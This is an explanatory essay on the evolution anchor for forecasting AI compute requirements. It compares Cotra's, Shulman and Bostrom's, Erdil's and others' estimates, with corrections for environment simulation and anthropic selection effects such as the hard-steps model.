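Shulman and Bostrom's range is a speed, while Cotra's 10^41 is a total amount of computation. People often mistake the range for a total because Shulman and Bostrom give it in "FLOPS", which looks like a plural, and describe it as pertaining to the number of neural computations in our evolutionary past. Readers who make this mistake will place Cotra's figure inside the range, three orders of magnitude below the top.

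A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so running for a year at the corrected range of 10^34 to 10^44 FLOP/s takes a total of 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP. Cotra's estimate is slightly below this range. The choice of one year doesn't affect the total, because a computer that ran for ten years could do the same computation at a tenth of the speed.

The same mistake can make current AI systems look far more impressive than they are. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* quotes an Epoch AI estimate that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Cotra estimates that animals' brains together perform 10^25 FLOP/s. The first figure is a total and the second is a rate, so all of GPT-4's training equals about two seconds of evolution by her count.

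### How far the two counts agree

Shulman and Bostrom's lowest estimate of the computation done by animal brains is 10^25 FLOP/s, the same rate that Cotra assumed. Their total is three times hers only because they count a billion years, or about 3 × 10^16 seconds, while she used 10^16 seconds. The matching rates support the estimate less than they appear to, because the two calculations assume different numbers of neurons and different amounts of computation per neuron.

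*C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so Cotra's 10^21 worms have about 3 × 10^23 in total, a thirtieth of Shulman and Bostrom's 10^25. But Cotra assumes more computation per neuron, about 33 FLOP/s. At that rate, Shulman and Bostrom's neurons would perform about 3 × 10^42 FLOP over 10^16 seconds, about thirty times Cotra's figure. Most of this gap disappears if the typical insect has 3,000 neurons, which fits Shulman and Bostrom's remark about the smaller species. With the same tenfold allowance for other animals, animals other than the worms would then have 3 × 10^23 neurons, about as many as the worms have.

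Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, wrote that the evolution anchor treated every animal other than nematodes as a rounding error, and that this was correct. That is doubtful, because insects and the other animals in Shulman and Bostrom's count may together have between one and about thirty times as many neurons as nematodes. Including them would probably multiply Cotra's total by between two and about thirty, well within the uncertainty she allowed for.

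The amount of computation per neuron matters much more. Cotra's figure for the human brain came from a report by her colleague Joe Carlsmith, published by Coefficient Giving. Carlsmith's median for running one type of brain model was about 10^15 FLOP/s, and he warned that this was not the one true equivalent of a brain. Ahuja and Schmidt note that the estimates in his report range from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists three more from a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom: 10^18 FLOP/s to simulate the brain as a network of spiking neurons, 10^22 to include its electrical physiology, and 10^25 to include its chemistry.

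An estimate that models human brains in more detail should also model worm brains in more detail. This raises the total computation but leaves the ratio between the two roughly unchanged. At 10^22 FLOP/s per human brain, seven orders of magnitude above Cotra's figure, her method would give a total of about 10^48 FLOP.

These higher numbers, though, estimate the computation needed to copy what a neuron does physically. A developer who wants intelligence needs only enough of that detail to get the same behaviour, and AI Impacts quotes the researcher Eric Drexler's conclusion that computers running at about 10^15 FLOP/s already exceed the brain's basic functional capacity. That favours the lower part of Shulman and Bostrom's range. Reaching the top of that range would require simulating every insect neuron at the most computationally demanding level of detail they considered, and nothing in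 their argument suggests that evolving intelligence depends on doing so.

### A ceiling from sunlight

Energy offers a way to limit the total without counting animals. Erasing a bit of information always releases a small amount of heat, however well someone designs the computer. The minimum, known as the Landauer limit, is:

energy per bit = k × T × ln(2)

Here T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.4 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. At 300 K, erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules. Life on Earth runs almost entirely on sunlight, so the sunlight reaching the planet limits how many bits evolution could have erased.

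The researcher Ege Erdil used this idea in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*. Ahuja and Schmidt set out the steps. The Earth absorbs about 4 × 10^24 joules a year and radiates the same amount back into space. At 3 K, roughly the temperature of space, that is enough to erase about 10^47 bits a year. Erdil then made four reductions:

- two orders of magnitude, because the Earth's surface is at about 300 K and not 3 K;
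- two or three, because each FLOP probably took evolution 100 to 1,000 bit erasures;
- four or five, because real physical systems use far more energy than the Landauer limit requires;
- two or three, because most of the energy has nothing to do with evolution.

This left about 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. The reductions total ten to thirteen orders of magnitude, so the same steps could give anything from 10^43 to 10^46 FLOP. Erdil presented 10^45 as "sufficiently big to be safe".

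The human brain provides a check on the two reductions that concern efficiency. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Carlsmith asked Wolpert, a physicist, whether the Landauer limit could cap the computation needed to match a brain. Dividing the brain's power, about 20 watts, by the minimum energy needed to erase a bit gives about 7 × 10^21 bit erasures a second, nearly seven orders of magnitude above Carlsmith's median of 10^15 FLOP/s. Erdil allowed six to eight orders of magnitude for the same gap, so the two are consistent. But both depend on knowing how much computation a brain does, and Wolpert thought scientists were "basically clueless" about how it computes.

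A commenter on Erdil's post objected to calling brains inefficient, because switching a bit reliably takes about 1.6 × 10^-19 joules, more than fifty times the Landauer minimum at 300 K, and most of the energy in any real computer goes into moving information along its wires. Brains may be close to the best that physics allows for a machine of their kind. If so, the reduction for real physical systems reflects energy that any computer has to use more than a guess about how wasteful evolution was.

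Erdil's number is 10,000 times Cotra's, but the two don't conflict. Erdil's 10^45 is a limit on what animals could have computed with the energy available, and Cotra's 10^41 is an estimate of what they did compute. The limit holds even if animals computed far less. A limit that assumes less about how animals used their energy will be higher.

Ahuja and Schmidt tried to lower the limit. They reasoned that an average joule of sunlight produces less computation than a joule used by a human, since the atmosphere and the ground absorb much of the light before any animal can use it. They therefore replaced the Landauer limit with human efficiency. Their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, calculates the energy used per FLOP in two ways. One divides the energy in a person's food by the brain's computation, and the other divides only the energy that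 the brain uses. Dividing the Earth's energy supply by each result gave upper limits of 2 × 10^40 FLOP using the body's energy and 6 × 10^40 using the brain's. The second is higher because the brain gets more computation out of each joule than the whole body does. Their best guesses were lower, at about 2 × 10^37 and 9 × 10^37.

These limits are just below Cotra's estimate, and Ahuja and Schmidt, who published the work as a draft, suggested that readers who accept the method might use 2 × 10^40 in place of 10^41. However, the inputs they quote give much higher limits. A billion years at 4 × 10^24 joules a year is 4 × 10^33 joules. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, which brings the total to 2 × 10^47 FLOP, about three million times the published limit. Using the power consumption of the whole body, assumed to be 100 watts, gives 4 × 10^46 FLOP,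 which exceeds the published limit for the body by a similar factor. Their report doesn't explain the difference.

Erdil's allowance for energy unrelated to evolution would lower the brain-based limit to between 2 × 10^44 and 2 × 10^45, close to his own result. With these inputs, the limit from sunlight excludes totals far above 10^45 but allows both 10^41 and 10^44, so the apparent agreement between Ahuja and Schmidt's limits and Cotra's estimate is not good evidence that she was right.

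### The figures in circulation

*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* gives a much larger figure than any other published estimate. It counts atoms instead of neurons, on the grounds that natural selection acts on whole organisms and their surroundings. It assumes 10^28 atoms for each of 10^10 people, multiplies by a million to cover other life and the environment, and counts one operation per atom per second. Over 10^16 seconds, this comes to 10^60 FLOP. The post gives 10^70, which Ahuja and Schmidt took to be a typo.

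The table gives each figure as published, followed by the total that its stated inputs imply.

| Source | What it measures | Published figure | Total implied by the inputs (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | All nervous systems since the first neurons, based on nematodes | 10^41 FLOP | 10^41 |
| Shulman and Bostrom | 10^25 neurons over a billion years | 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s for one year | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 |
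| *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* | A million generations of a billion mammals | 10^39 to 10^43 FLOP | 10^37 to 10^41 |
| Erdil | Upper limit from the Earth's energy and the Landauer limit | 10^45 FLOP | 10^43 to 10^46 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, body | Upper limit from the Earth's energy and the body's efficiency | 2 × 10^40 FLOP | 4 × 10^46 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, brain | Upper limit from the Earth's energy and the brain's efficiency | 6 × 10^40 FLOP | 2 × 10^47 |
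| *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* | Every atom in living things and their surroundings | 10^70 FLOP | 10^60 |
| *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* | Cotra's anchor, as Alexander reports it | 10^45 FLOP | 10^41 in Cotra's report |

The last row is the most likely to mislead, because Alexander's retrospective is recent and many people will first read about the anchor there. He describes 10^45 as the number of calculations in the brains of all animals throughout evolution, but Cotra's estimate of the same quantity was 10,000 times smaller. He gives no source for the higher number. It matches Erdil's upper bound, which Ahuja and Schmidt list as an "updated evolution anchor" alongside Cotra's original, so a reader could easily mistake the upper bound for a revised estimate.

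## Adding the environment, bodies and the range of designs

Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP counts only the computation done by nervous systems. But neurons respond to food, predators, weather and the animal's own limbs, which nature provided without anyone having to calculate them. A developer who reran evolution on a computer would have to simulate these too. Depending on how much of the world the developer includes, the simulation adds almost nothing to the estimate or so much that the estimate is far too low.

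### Computing the world as well as the brains

In *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* (2022), Nuño Sempere accepted the worm count as plausible but argued that it left out the worms' environment. He compared the problem to training AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, where a computer has to keep track of the board as well as run the network. Alexey Guzey, who reviewed Sempere's post, added that counting only the neurons probably saves orders of magnitude of computation, but that nobody knows in advance how to make the right neurons fire without computing what the animal encounters.

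The extra compute needed depends on how detailed the world has to be. Sempere's range started with Minecraft, a video game set in a world of blocks, which needs hardware running at about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. It extended to a planet as large as Earth with a complex atmosphere, which might need far more compute than existing supercomputers could provide. He mentioned one supercomputer, built solely to simulate the atmosphere, that ran at 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

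Sempere recommended that people update by only 0.1% to 10% towards later dates for advanced AI. The lower figure was for people who track their forecasts carefully and don't much care about the evolution anchor. The higher figure was for people who had relied mostly on Cotra's report and now wanted to replace the evolution anchor's 10% share of it with much longer timelines. Anyone who cared mainly about the evolution anchor could update by more. Sempere had found the anchor especially persuasive himself, because he believed that literally rerunning evolution would probably produce something as intelligent as humans.

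Ahuja and Schmidt turned Sempere's range into totals by assuming that the hardware ran for 10^16 seconds. Minecraft came to 5 × 10^27 FLOP. For the planet, they used a global atmosphere model that ran on a machine with a peak speed of 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s, giving 4 × 10^29 FLOP. Both totals are more than eleven orders of magnitude below Cotra's, so they left the anchor at 10^41.

The figure for the atmosphere is too high, because that machine simulated a day of weather in about 25 minutes. It used 4 × 10^16 FLOP per simulated day, or about 5 × 10^11 per simulated second, the same as Minecraft. But neither program simulates the detail a worm would sense. A global weather model divides the planet into cells kilometres across, and a single game of Minecraft has no room for 10^21 animals. These totals are small because they cover only one crude simulated world, shared by every animal in history.

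### The cost per creature

A fairer test is to ask how much computation each animal's surroundings require:

total FLOP = number of animals × (FLOP/s for the brain + FLOP/s for the surroundings) × seconds

Each of Cotra's 10^21 worms needs 10^4 FLOP/s for its brain. If simulating each worm's share of the environment takes the same amount, the total doubles to 2 × 10^41 FLOP. Above that level, the environment takes more computation than the brains. At 10^7 FLOP/s per worm, the total is about 10^44 FLOP. Even then the simulated world would be fairly simple, since Minecraft takes 50,000 times as much computation as each worm's share.

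Misha Yagudin, another reviewer of Sempere's post, suggested how to judge such results. If the environment added 10% to the compute, the difference would be within the precision of Cotra's model. An environment that needed as much compute as the brains would be concerning, ten times as much would mean the estimate was a mistake, and 10^10 times as much would be "a disaster". By that standard, 10^7 FLOP/s per worm is well above his threshold for a mistake, although it is still within the broad range of uncertainty Cotra gave her own figure.

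A commenter on the post asked instead how detailed an environment a developer could simulate without adding much compute. If the neurons take 10^25 FLOP/s, another 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s for the environment would barely change the total. Spread over the Earth's surface, about 5 × 10^14 square metres, this would provide roughly one high-end graphics card, at about 10^12 FLOP/s, for every ten-metre square. Divided among 10 billion human-sized creatures, it would give each about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which the commenter thought enough for nearly photorealistic surroundings. Giving every worm even a modest graphics card, at 10^11 FLOP/s, would raise the total to 10^48 FLOP.

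| What the developer simulates | FLOP/s | Total over 10^16 seconds (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| One Minecraft-like world | 5 × 10^11 | 5 × 10^27 |
| A weather supercomputer running continuously | 6 × 10^16 | 6 × 10^32 |
| A powerful graphics card for each of 10^10 human-sized creatures | 4 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^40 |
| Cotra's worm brains, with no surroundings | 10^25 | 10^41 |
| Surroundings at 10^7 FLOP/s for each worm | 10^28 | 10^44 |
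| A modest graphics card for each worm | 10^32 | 10^48 |

Sempere doubted that the world would divide neatly into squares, because creatures and objects move between them and the computer has to handle the boundaries. The commenter had also suggested reducing computation by simulating in detail only the places where there are creatures. Sempere accepted this but worried about keeping such a world consistent and thought it would need more memory.

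How much the environment adds to the estimate depends on which animals' brains a forecaster counts. A worm's brain computes so little that simulating almost any surroundings would take more computation than the brain itself. A human brain, at Cotra's 10^15 FLOP/s, takes as much computation as 2,000 games of Minecraft, so its surroundings could be quite detailed before they required more than the brain. Sempere's objection is therefore strongest for tiny animals, which make up most of Cotra's total. A forecaster who excludes modern worms as irrelevant to human evolution can avoid much of the added computation, but not all of it, because our early ancestors were also tiny.

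### Bodies and brain designs

Jennifer Lin had raised the problem of the environment a few months earlier in *A review of the bio anchors report* (2022), along with two other omissions, one of which was the body. According to Ahuja and Schmidt's summary, Lin argued that a rerun of evolution would need to connect brains to the simulated world through sensors and effectors, in place of eyes and muscles. Otherwise selection would have no behaviour to act on. Lin didn't expect this to hold up progress, given how good virtual reality had become, but thought that running the simulation could account for a significant fraction of the total compute.

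Shulman and Bostrom rejected evolving robots in the real world as far too slow and expensive, although it might seem to avoid the computation needed to simulate an environment. The robots would have to survive and reproduce in the wild, and because they would do so in real time, repeating important steps in evolution might take millions of years.

Bodies also do some computing. Another commenter on Sempere's post pointed out that simple organisms solve quite complex optimisation problems using cells other than neurons, and gave the immune system as an example of what a simulation might have to include. A budget that covers only physics and graphics leaves out this computation.

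Lin's other omission was the range of brain designs available to evolution. Developers usually fix a neural network's architecture, meaning how its parts connect, before they train it, whereas evolution varied the architecture too. In a passage that Ahuja and Schmidt quote, Lin noted that brains have much more complicated connections than the networks of 2020, with signals running backwards as well as forwards. The rules for how a brain's state changes over time also seem more complicated, and its architecture can change during the animal's life. Lin thought researchers didn't know how to specify a set of designs that included all this.

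Lin proposed that researchers define a set of designs large enough to contain the brains that evolution produced, then estimate how much computation different search methods would need to find a general intelligence in that set. The computation needed to try every design would be an upper bound. Ahuja and Schmidt felt they lacked the expertise to make a numerical estimate.

A count that starts with the first neurons may also leave out some of the relevant evolution. Shulman and Bostrom cite Eric Baum's argument that the organisation of the genome was a valuable way of representing designs for an evolutionary search. If so, natural selection had already made good brains easier to find before any brains existed.

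A developer can cover the compute an environment requires by adding a few orders of magnitude, but that won't fix a badly chosen set of designs. A set that is too narrow may contain no general intelligence. A commenter on Lin's *A review of the bio anchors report* argued that if the set is too broad, the search may never reach one, even with 10^44 FLOP. The judges who awarded the review a contest prize made a similar point in their summary, writing that the evolution anchor may not be a bound on timelines if nobody can specify the set.

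The commenter doubted that this was likely, and described Lin as giving about a 50% chance that the brain has a special architecture outside the reach of current algorithms, compared with Cotra's 10%. The commenter thought even 5% was generous given the history of AI progress. Lin agreed that the dispute came down to different starting assumptions, but saw that as the problem, because someone who thinks the brain contains a lot of such "special sauce" may find Cotra's whole calculation unconvincing.

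### Simulating every atom

*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* gives the most extreme estimate, 10^60 FLOP. It includes everything by counting atoms, at one operation per second each. The post argues that neurons deserve no special place in a count of evolution's work. Counting the brain's computation makes sense for one person's lifetime, because the brain does the learning, but over evolutionary time it is DNA that changes. An animal's thoughts affect the DNA of later generations only by helping or hindering its survival and reproduction, and its heart, gut and surroundings affect it in the same way.

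The argument shows that more than neurons affected the outcome, but it doesn't show that a developer would have to simulate every influence atom by atom. For example, a heart matters to natural selection because it affects how long the animal can run, which a simulation could represent with a simple rule. Ahuja and Schmidt also objected that the post gives no basis for its millionfold allowance for other life and the environment, and that many of the atoms in human bodies were probably irrelevant to intelligence.

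If atomic detail were necessary, though, 10^60 would be far too low. Atoms affect one another, so the compute needed rises faster than their number. Molecular simulations also tend to advance in steps of about 10^-15 seconds, and even one operation per atom per step would bring the total to 10^75 FLOP. The energy Earth receives from sunlight doesn't limit the compute needed to simulate the Earth because, as Ahuja and Schmidt pointed out, simulating a physical process can take more energy than the process itself.

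Ahuja and Schmidt first tried to find a defensible estimate between the cost of running Minecraft and the cost of simulating atoms. They gave up after about twenty hours on two approaches. They spent five of those hours trying to extrapolate from the cost of existing simulations, but a world with evolving animals would involve many more interactions, and they couldn't tell how the cost would grow. They spent the rest looking for the least detailed world that could still produce intelligent life. One idea was to include only as much detail as human senses can detect, but that would leave out microorganisms and other species that shaped human evolution without being intelligent.

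They also saw a deeper problem with the second approach. A smaller world would hold fewer animals, so they would have to reduce the population as well. The result would then reflect their guess about what evolution could have worked with, although they had consulted evolutionary history to find out what it actually used.

### Worlds built for the purpose

Shulman and Bostrom considered the computation needed to simulate bodies and environments a decade before Sempere, and they expected it to be manageable. They accepted that a physically realistic world would take far more computation than a toy one, and that complete microscopic accuracy would be infeasible. But they thought the best environment for evolving intelligence was unlikely to be a close copy of nature. A developer could build an artificial environment that rewards abstract reasoning and general problem-solving, and leave out the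 parts of nature that reward very fast reflexes or finely tuned eyesight.

Such an environment could reduce the 10^41 FLOP for the brains, as well as the computation needed for whatever surrounds them. Shulman and Bostrom thought a well-designed test could probably measure a creature's competence in far fewer operations than it takes to simulate its brain throughout its natural life. They noted that AI programs already developed in very abstract settings, such as symbolic mathematics and simple game tournaments.

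Researchers have begun to try something similar on a small scale. The Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* describes a project in which simple software agents, each controlled by a small neural network, live on a grid with resources, obstacles and other agents. They receive no learning signal and change only through mutation and survival. Such a simple environment takes very little compute to run, but whether anything so simple could lead to general intelligence is still a matter of opinion.

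Experience with ordinary AI training suggests that environments may add relatively little computation. Cotra considered this in her report and decided against a separate term for environments. She thought the extra computation was negligible for models that work with text, images or sound. For agents that play video games, she understood that running the game took roughly as much computation as running the agent. She didn't expect the computation needed for environments to grow faster than that needed for the models inside them. If evolution's environment also took about as much computation as its brains, the anchor would only double.

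A comment on *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* argues that nobody had failed to master Go for lack of a program that implemented the rules, and that collecting the text wasn't the hard part of training GPT-3. But one participant in the discussion of Sempere's post observed that an agent in a simulation can try things and see what happens. To replace the simulation with stored data, someone would have to record the world's response to every action the agent might take.

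Developers now train AI agents in environments that combine a task, a way to interact with it and a way to grade the result. Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* advises builders to balance realism with computational efficiency by choosing which parts of a complex system to simulate fully and which to imitate using less compute. Realism evidently takes enough compute to be worth limiting, but these environments train models that have already learned a great deal from human data. Evolution had to start from a primitive nerve net, so it may have needed a much richer environment.

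### Whether anyone has to rerun evolution

Yagudin questioned whether Cotra meant a literal rerun of evolution. The anchor may only compare the efficiency of evolution and AI training as searches, in which case 10^41 FLOP measures how much brain activity evolution needed before it found a general intelligence. An AI developer could use the same amount of compute to train a huge model on data that takes little compute to generate, without simulating any animals. One commenter suggested that the training might consist of playing fairly simple games for an extremely long time.

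This reading avoids most of the computation needed to simulate the environment, but it weakens the evidence for the anchor. Evolution produced human intelligence once, with real bodies in a real world, and we don't know that the same amount of computation would be enough in a much simpler setting. Another commenter therefore argued that anyone using evolution as a generous upper bound should include its complications, even if AI probably wouldn't need them.

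The compute estimates from the two readings may also change at different rates. A commenter who put very little weight on the anchor nonetheless noted that estimates of algorithmic progress come from machine learning, and that the compute needed to simulate a world may not fall at the same rate. If a developer did need an elaborate environment, better training algorithms would reduce only part of the total compute.

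## Correcting for the fact that only successes are observed

Cotra's 10^41 FLOP is an estimate of how much animal brains computed on a planet where evolution produced intelligence. Anyone who makes such an estimate lives on a planet like that, even if evolution fails to produce intelligence almost everywhere else. If it usually fails, a developer who reran evolution with the same amount of computation would usually fail too, and succeeding reliably could take far more than 10^41 FLOP.

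Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, compares intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect to live on a planet without it, so finding it here is evidence that it is fairly easy. The same reasoning doesn't work for intelligence because of an observation selection effect: every intelligent species finds that intelligence evolved on its planet, however hard that was.

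Shulman and Bostrom describe two possibilities. Under "Non-hard Intelligence", there are many simple algorithms for intelligence, small improvements lead smoothly from one to the next, and human-level intelligence develops on most planets with life. Under "Hard Intelligence", workable algorithms are so rare that human-level intelligence develops on only one such planet in 10^1000. In either case, any civilisation would see that evolution had produced intelligence on its own planet. But under Hard Intelligence, a developer would have to simulate about 10^1000 planets to expect one success, which would raise Cotra's estimate to 10^1041 FLOP.

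### Reasoning from our own existence

Philosophers disagree about how much we can learn from the fact that we exist. According to the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), an observer should reason as if they were a random member of a group of observers called the reference class, such as all humans or all evolved intelligent beings. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that existing at all is a reason to favour theories on which many observers exist.

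Shulman and Bostrom explain the difference with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people, in rooms 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. Someone learns that they are in one of the first ten rooms. By SSA, heads and tails were equally likely beforehand, and the news favours heads by 100 to 1, because everyone is in those rooms after heads but only 1% of people are after tails. By SIA, tails was 100 times as likely beforehand, because it results in 100 times as many people. The news cancels this out, leaving heads and tails equally likely.

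If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, then under SSA our existence is no evidence for Non-hard Intelligence, or that 10^41 FLOP would usually be enough, since every member of the class comes from a planet where evolution succeeded. Under SIA, our existence favours Non-hard Intelligence by a factor of 10^1000, because that hypothesis implies 10^1000 times as many observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom point out that someone who accepts SIA should therefore reject Hard Intelligence almost regardless of the evidence. Even if other evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable as the alternative, they should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it was false.

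Even under SIA, intelligence could be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, so Cotra's estimate might still need a modest correction. If intelligence evolved quickly and reliably, few observers would find, as we do, that it took 4.5 billion years, and aliens might have colonised the Earth before humans appeared. But SIA has consequences that many people find hard to accept. For example, anyone who gives even a tiny initial probability to there being infinitely many observers like us must end up certain of it.

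Another response is to deny that there is a selection effect. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) summarises an argument of this kind by Whitmire. Before life began, Earth was indistinguishable from other lifeless planets of its type, so Whitmire treats it as a representative example and takes the later appearance of life as evidence that life starts easily. If this argument worked, it would work for intelligence too. However, we study Earth only because life appeared here, so considering the planet as it was before life began doesn't remove the selection effect.

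### Abilities that evolved more than once

Someone who accepts SSA but not SIA needs evidence that the selection effect doesn't guarantee. Intelligent observers will always find that every ability their ancestors needed evolved at least once, but those abilities needn't have evolved in other lineages too. Shulman and Bostrom therefore returned to Moravec's point that clever behaviour evolved separately in several lineages (convergent evolution), which suggests that it didn't need extraordinary luck.

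The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a tiny, wormlike animal, lived at least 560 million years ago. Our ancestors separated from those of crows about 300 million years ago, and from those of elephants about 100 million years ago. Octopuses, crows and elephants all show complex learning and memory, as humans do. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants use tools and can pass the mirror test, which checks whether an animal recognises its reflection.

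Shulman gives three interpretations of this. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily once animals have simple nervous systems. The transition from clever animals to humans may instead be very difficult. Or the wormlike ancestor may have had an unusually good brain design, which its descendants could extend without much further luck.

The last possibility is hard to rule out. Eyes have evolved in many lineages, but Shulman and Bostrom note that they all use proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which the common ancestor already had. Neurons evolved only once, so octopuses, crows and elephants may all owe their intelligence to some feature of early nervous systems that almost never evolves. It may also be impossible to extend their brains to human-level intelligence, just as a chess program can beat people at chess but is little use for anything else.

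The lack of another species as intelligent as humans is also weak evidence about how easily intelligence evolves. Humans have contributed to many extinctions, including those of other hominins, and now occupy the niche that a second tool-using species would need. If the first such species usually prevents others from appearing, most civilisations will be alone on their planets even where intelligence evolves easily.

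### The hard-steps model

The timing of evolution provides separate evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans had appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected lifetime. Mills, Macalady and colleagues explain his reasoning in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024). If intelligence typically evolved much faster than stars age, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. Carter saw no direct connection between the evolution of intelligence and the aging of stars, so it would be a coincidence if they typically took about the same time. He concluded that intelligence typically takes much longer to evolve than a star lasts, and that only unusually lucky planets produce it in time. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) describes our late arrival as only weak evidence that intelligence evolves slowly,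 but suggests that the inference probably doesn't depend on how we define intelligence.

Carter attributed the delay to a few hard steps, meaning transitions whose expected waiting time is much longer than a planet stays habitable. Suppose a step takes *a* years on average and the planet is habitable for T years. If *a* is much larger than T, the chance that the step happens in time is about T/a. For N steps that must happen in order, the chance is about:

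chance of success = T^N / (N! × a1 × a2 × ... × aN)

N events can happen in N! orders, and only one of these orders counts. Because the chance of success grows as T^N, doubling the time doubles that chance with one hard step and multiplies it by about a thousand with ten. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) note in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that the same model describes cancer, which typically requires six or seven unlikely mutations in one cell.

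The difficulty of each step affects how many planets succeed, but has almost no effect on when the steps happen on the planets that do. There, the dates behave like N points scattered at random over the habitable period. They divide it into N + 1 gaps, including the one after the last step, and each gap has the same average length:

average gap = T / (N + 1)

Hanson illustrated this with someone who has an hour to pick several locks by trial and error, where we hear only about successful attempts. In those attempts, a lock that would normally take a million years takes about as long as one that would normally take ten hours. We can therefore estimate the number of hard steps from their spacing, but not how hard each one was.

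The time left before Earth becomes uninhabitable gives an estimate of the spacing between hard steps. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, estimate the number of steps by dividing the time that intelligence took to evolve by the time remaining. Counting from 4.4 billion years ago, when water was flowing on Earth, gives four or five steps if a billion years remain, as earlier researchers assumed. Graham and colleagues' new climate model suggests land plants could survive for up to 1.86 billion more years, which would lower the estimate to about 2.4. Hanson and colleagues obtained 3.9 from the time remaining and 12.5 from how soon life appeared, and suggested a middle estimate of at least six.

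The timing is strong evidence against a very large number of hard steps. Suppose 80% of the habitable period has passed. A planet that eventually completes all N steps has a 0.8^N chance of having completed them by this point, which is 21% for seven steps and about one in 70,000 for fifty. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that luck couldn't have sped up hundreds or thousands of separate transitions on the way to human intelligence.

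Their conclusion depends on the steps being permanent. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall's *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* extends Carter's model to include catastrophes that can undo a transition. On a planet with frequent catastrophes, evolution is more likely to succeed if later steps happen quickly, before a catastrophe destroys earlier progress. Hard steps can then be closer together than Carter's model predicts, and there may have been more of them. Shulman and Bostrom also considered this objection, but thought the effect would be much smaller than it first appears at plausible rates of catastrophe, because longer periods also give evolution more chances to succeed.

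Mills and colleagues argue that there may have been no hard steps. Complex life may have evolved readily once geological changes made Earth's surface suitable. Large animals need oxygen, for example, and for most of Earth's history the atmosphere had too little. If so, our late arrival reflects a slow change in the environment, and there is no luck to correct for. They present this as a testable alternative to Carter's model, which they don't claim to have disproved. Carter had already considered oxygen in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). He thought it more plausible that living things had raised the oxygen level, perhaps as a result of one of the hard steps.

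### Whether the change from apes to humans was a hard step

If the timing of hard steps rules out a rare accident in the human line, most of the luck must have come earlier, in stages that AI developers don't need to repeat, such as the origin of life. If hard steps were only six million years apart, the time since the split from chimpanzees, about 900 would fit into Earth's habitable lifetime, far more than the timing allows. Erdil therefore suggested that the whole transition from apes to humans was too quick to be a hard step. Mark Xu, who summarised Shulman and Bostrom's paper for people using biological anchors, also thought it unlikely that scaling up brains had involved any hard steps.

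Shulman and Bostrom's claim is weaker. They wrote that at most one hard step had probably occurred since the split from chimpanzees, which still allows for an improbable step in the evolution of human intelligence, where it would matter most. Carter's original candidates for hard steps, quoted in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026), were the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development". In 2007 he still treated the large human brain as the last hard step. Mills and colleagues found that every list of hard steps they surveyed included the origin of *Homo sapiens*, although they questioned whether humans are as unique as this assumes.

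These views are compatible if the human step became possible long before it happened. The model predicts the wait for a hard step, which can be much longer than the change itself takes. Suppose there were five hard steps in a habitable period of 5.5 billion years. If the human step became possible only when our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, the chance of a wait as short as six million years was about 0.5%. But if any animal with a nervous system could have taken it, the wait was about 600 million years, and the chance of a wait no longer than that was about 44%. Human intelligence could then be a rare accident that happened in an ape but not in crows, elephants or octopuses.

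*Computation complexity of AGI design* suggests how a rapid change could have involved an accident. In its model, intelligence has an easy part, which ordinary selection can improve, and a hard part, which contains most of the complexity. At first the easy part works with a crude substitute for the hard part. Then the hard part appears by sheer luck and replaces the substitute. Much of the brain could already have been in place by then, so the speed of the change would be weak evidence of how lucky it was.

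Shulman and Bostrom concluded that selection effects don't severely weaken the evolutionary argument for AI. SIA strongly supports the assumption that evolving intelligence was not extremely hard. SSA gives mixed and perhaps moderate support, mainly because clever animals evolved several times and the hard-steps model allows few recent steps. Neither kind of evidence would reveal an early dead end. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly almost everywhere, but most have a design that can't lead to human intelligence, and the first design to appear prevents any other from getting established. Few planets would then produce intelligence, but on those that did, evolution would have the same timing as if there were no such dead ends.

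### How much to add to the estimate

The simplest correction is to divide the computation done on Earth by the chance that a planet like Earth succeeds. Erdil estimated that chance from Hanson's work on aliens. If civilisations that expand through space arise about a billion light years apart, there is one for roughly every 10^20 planets, so the chance per planet is about 10^-20 over ten billion years. This raises Cotra's estimate from 10^41 to 10^61 FLOP, enough to run evolution separately on 10^20 planets.

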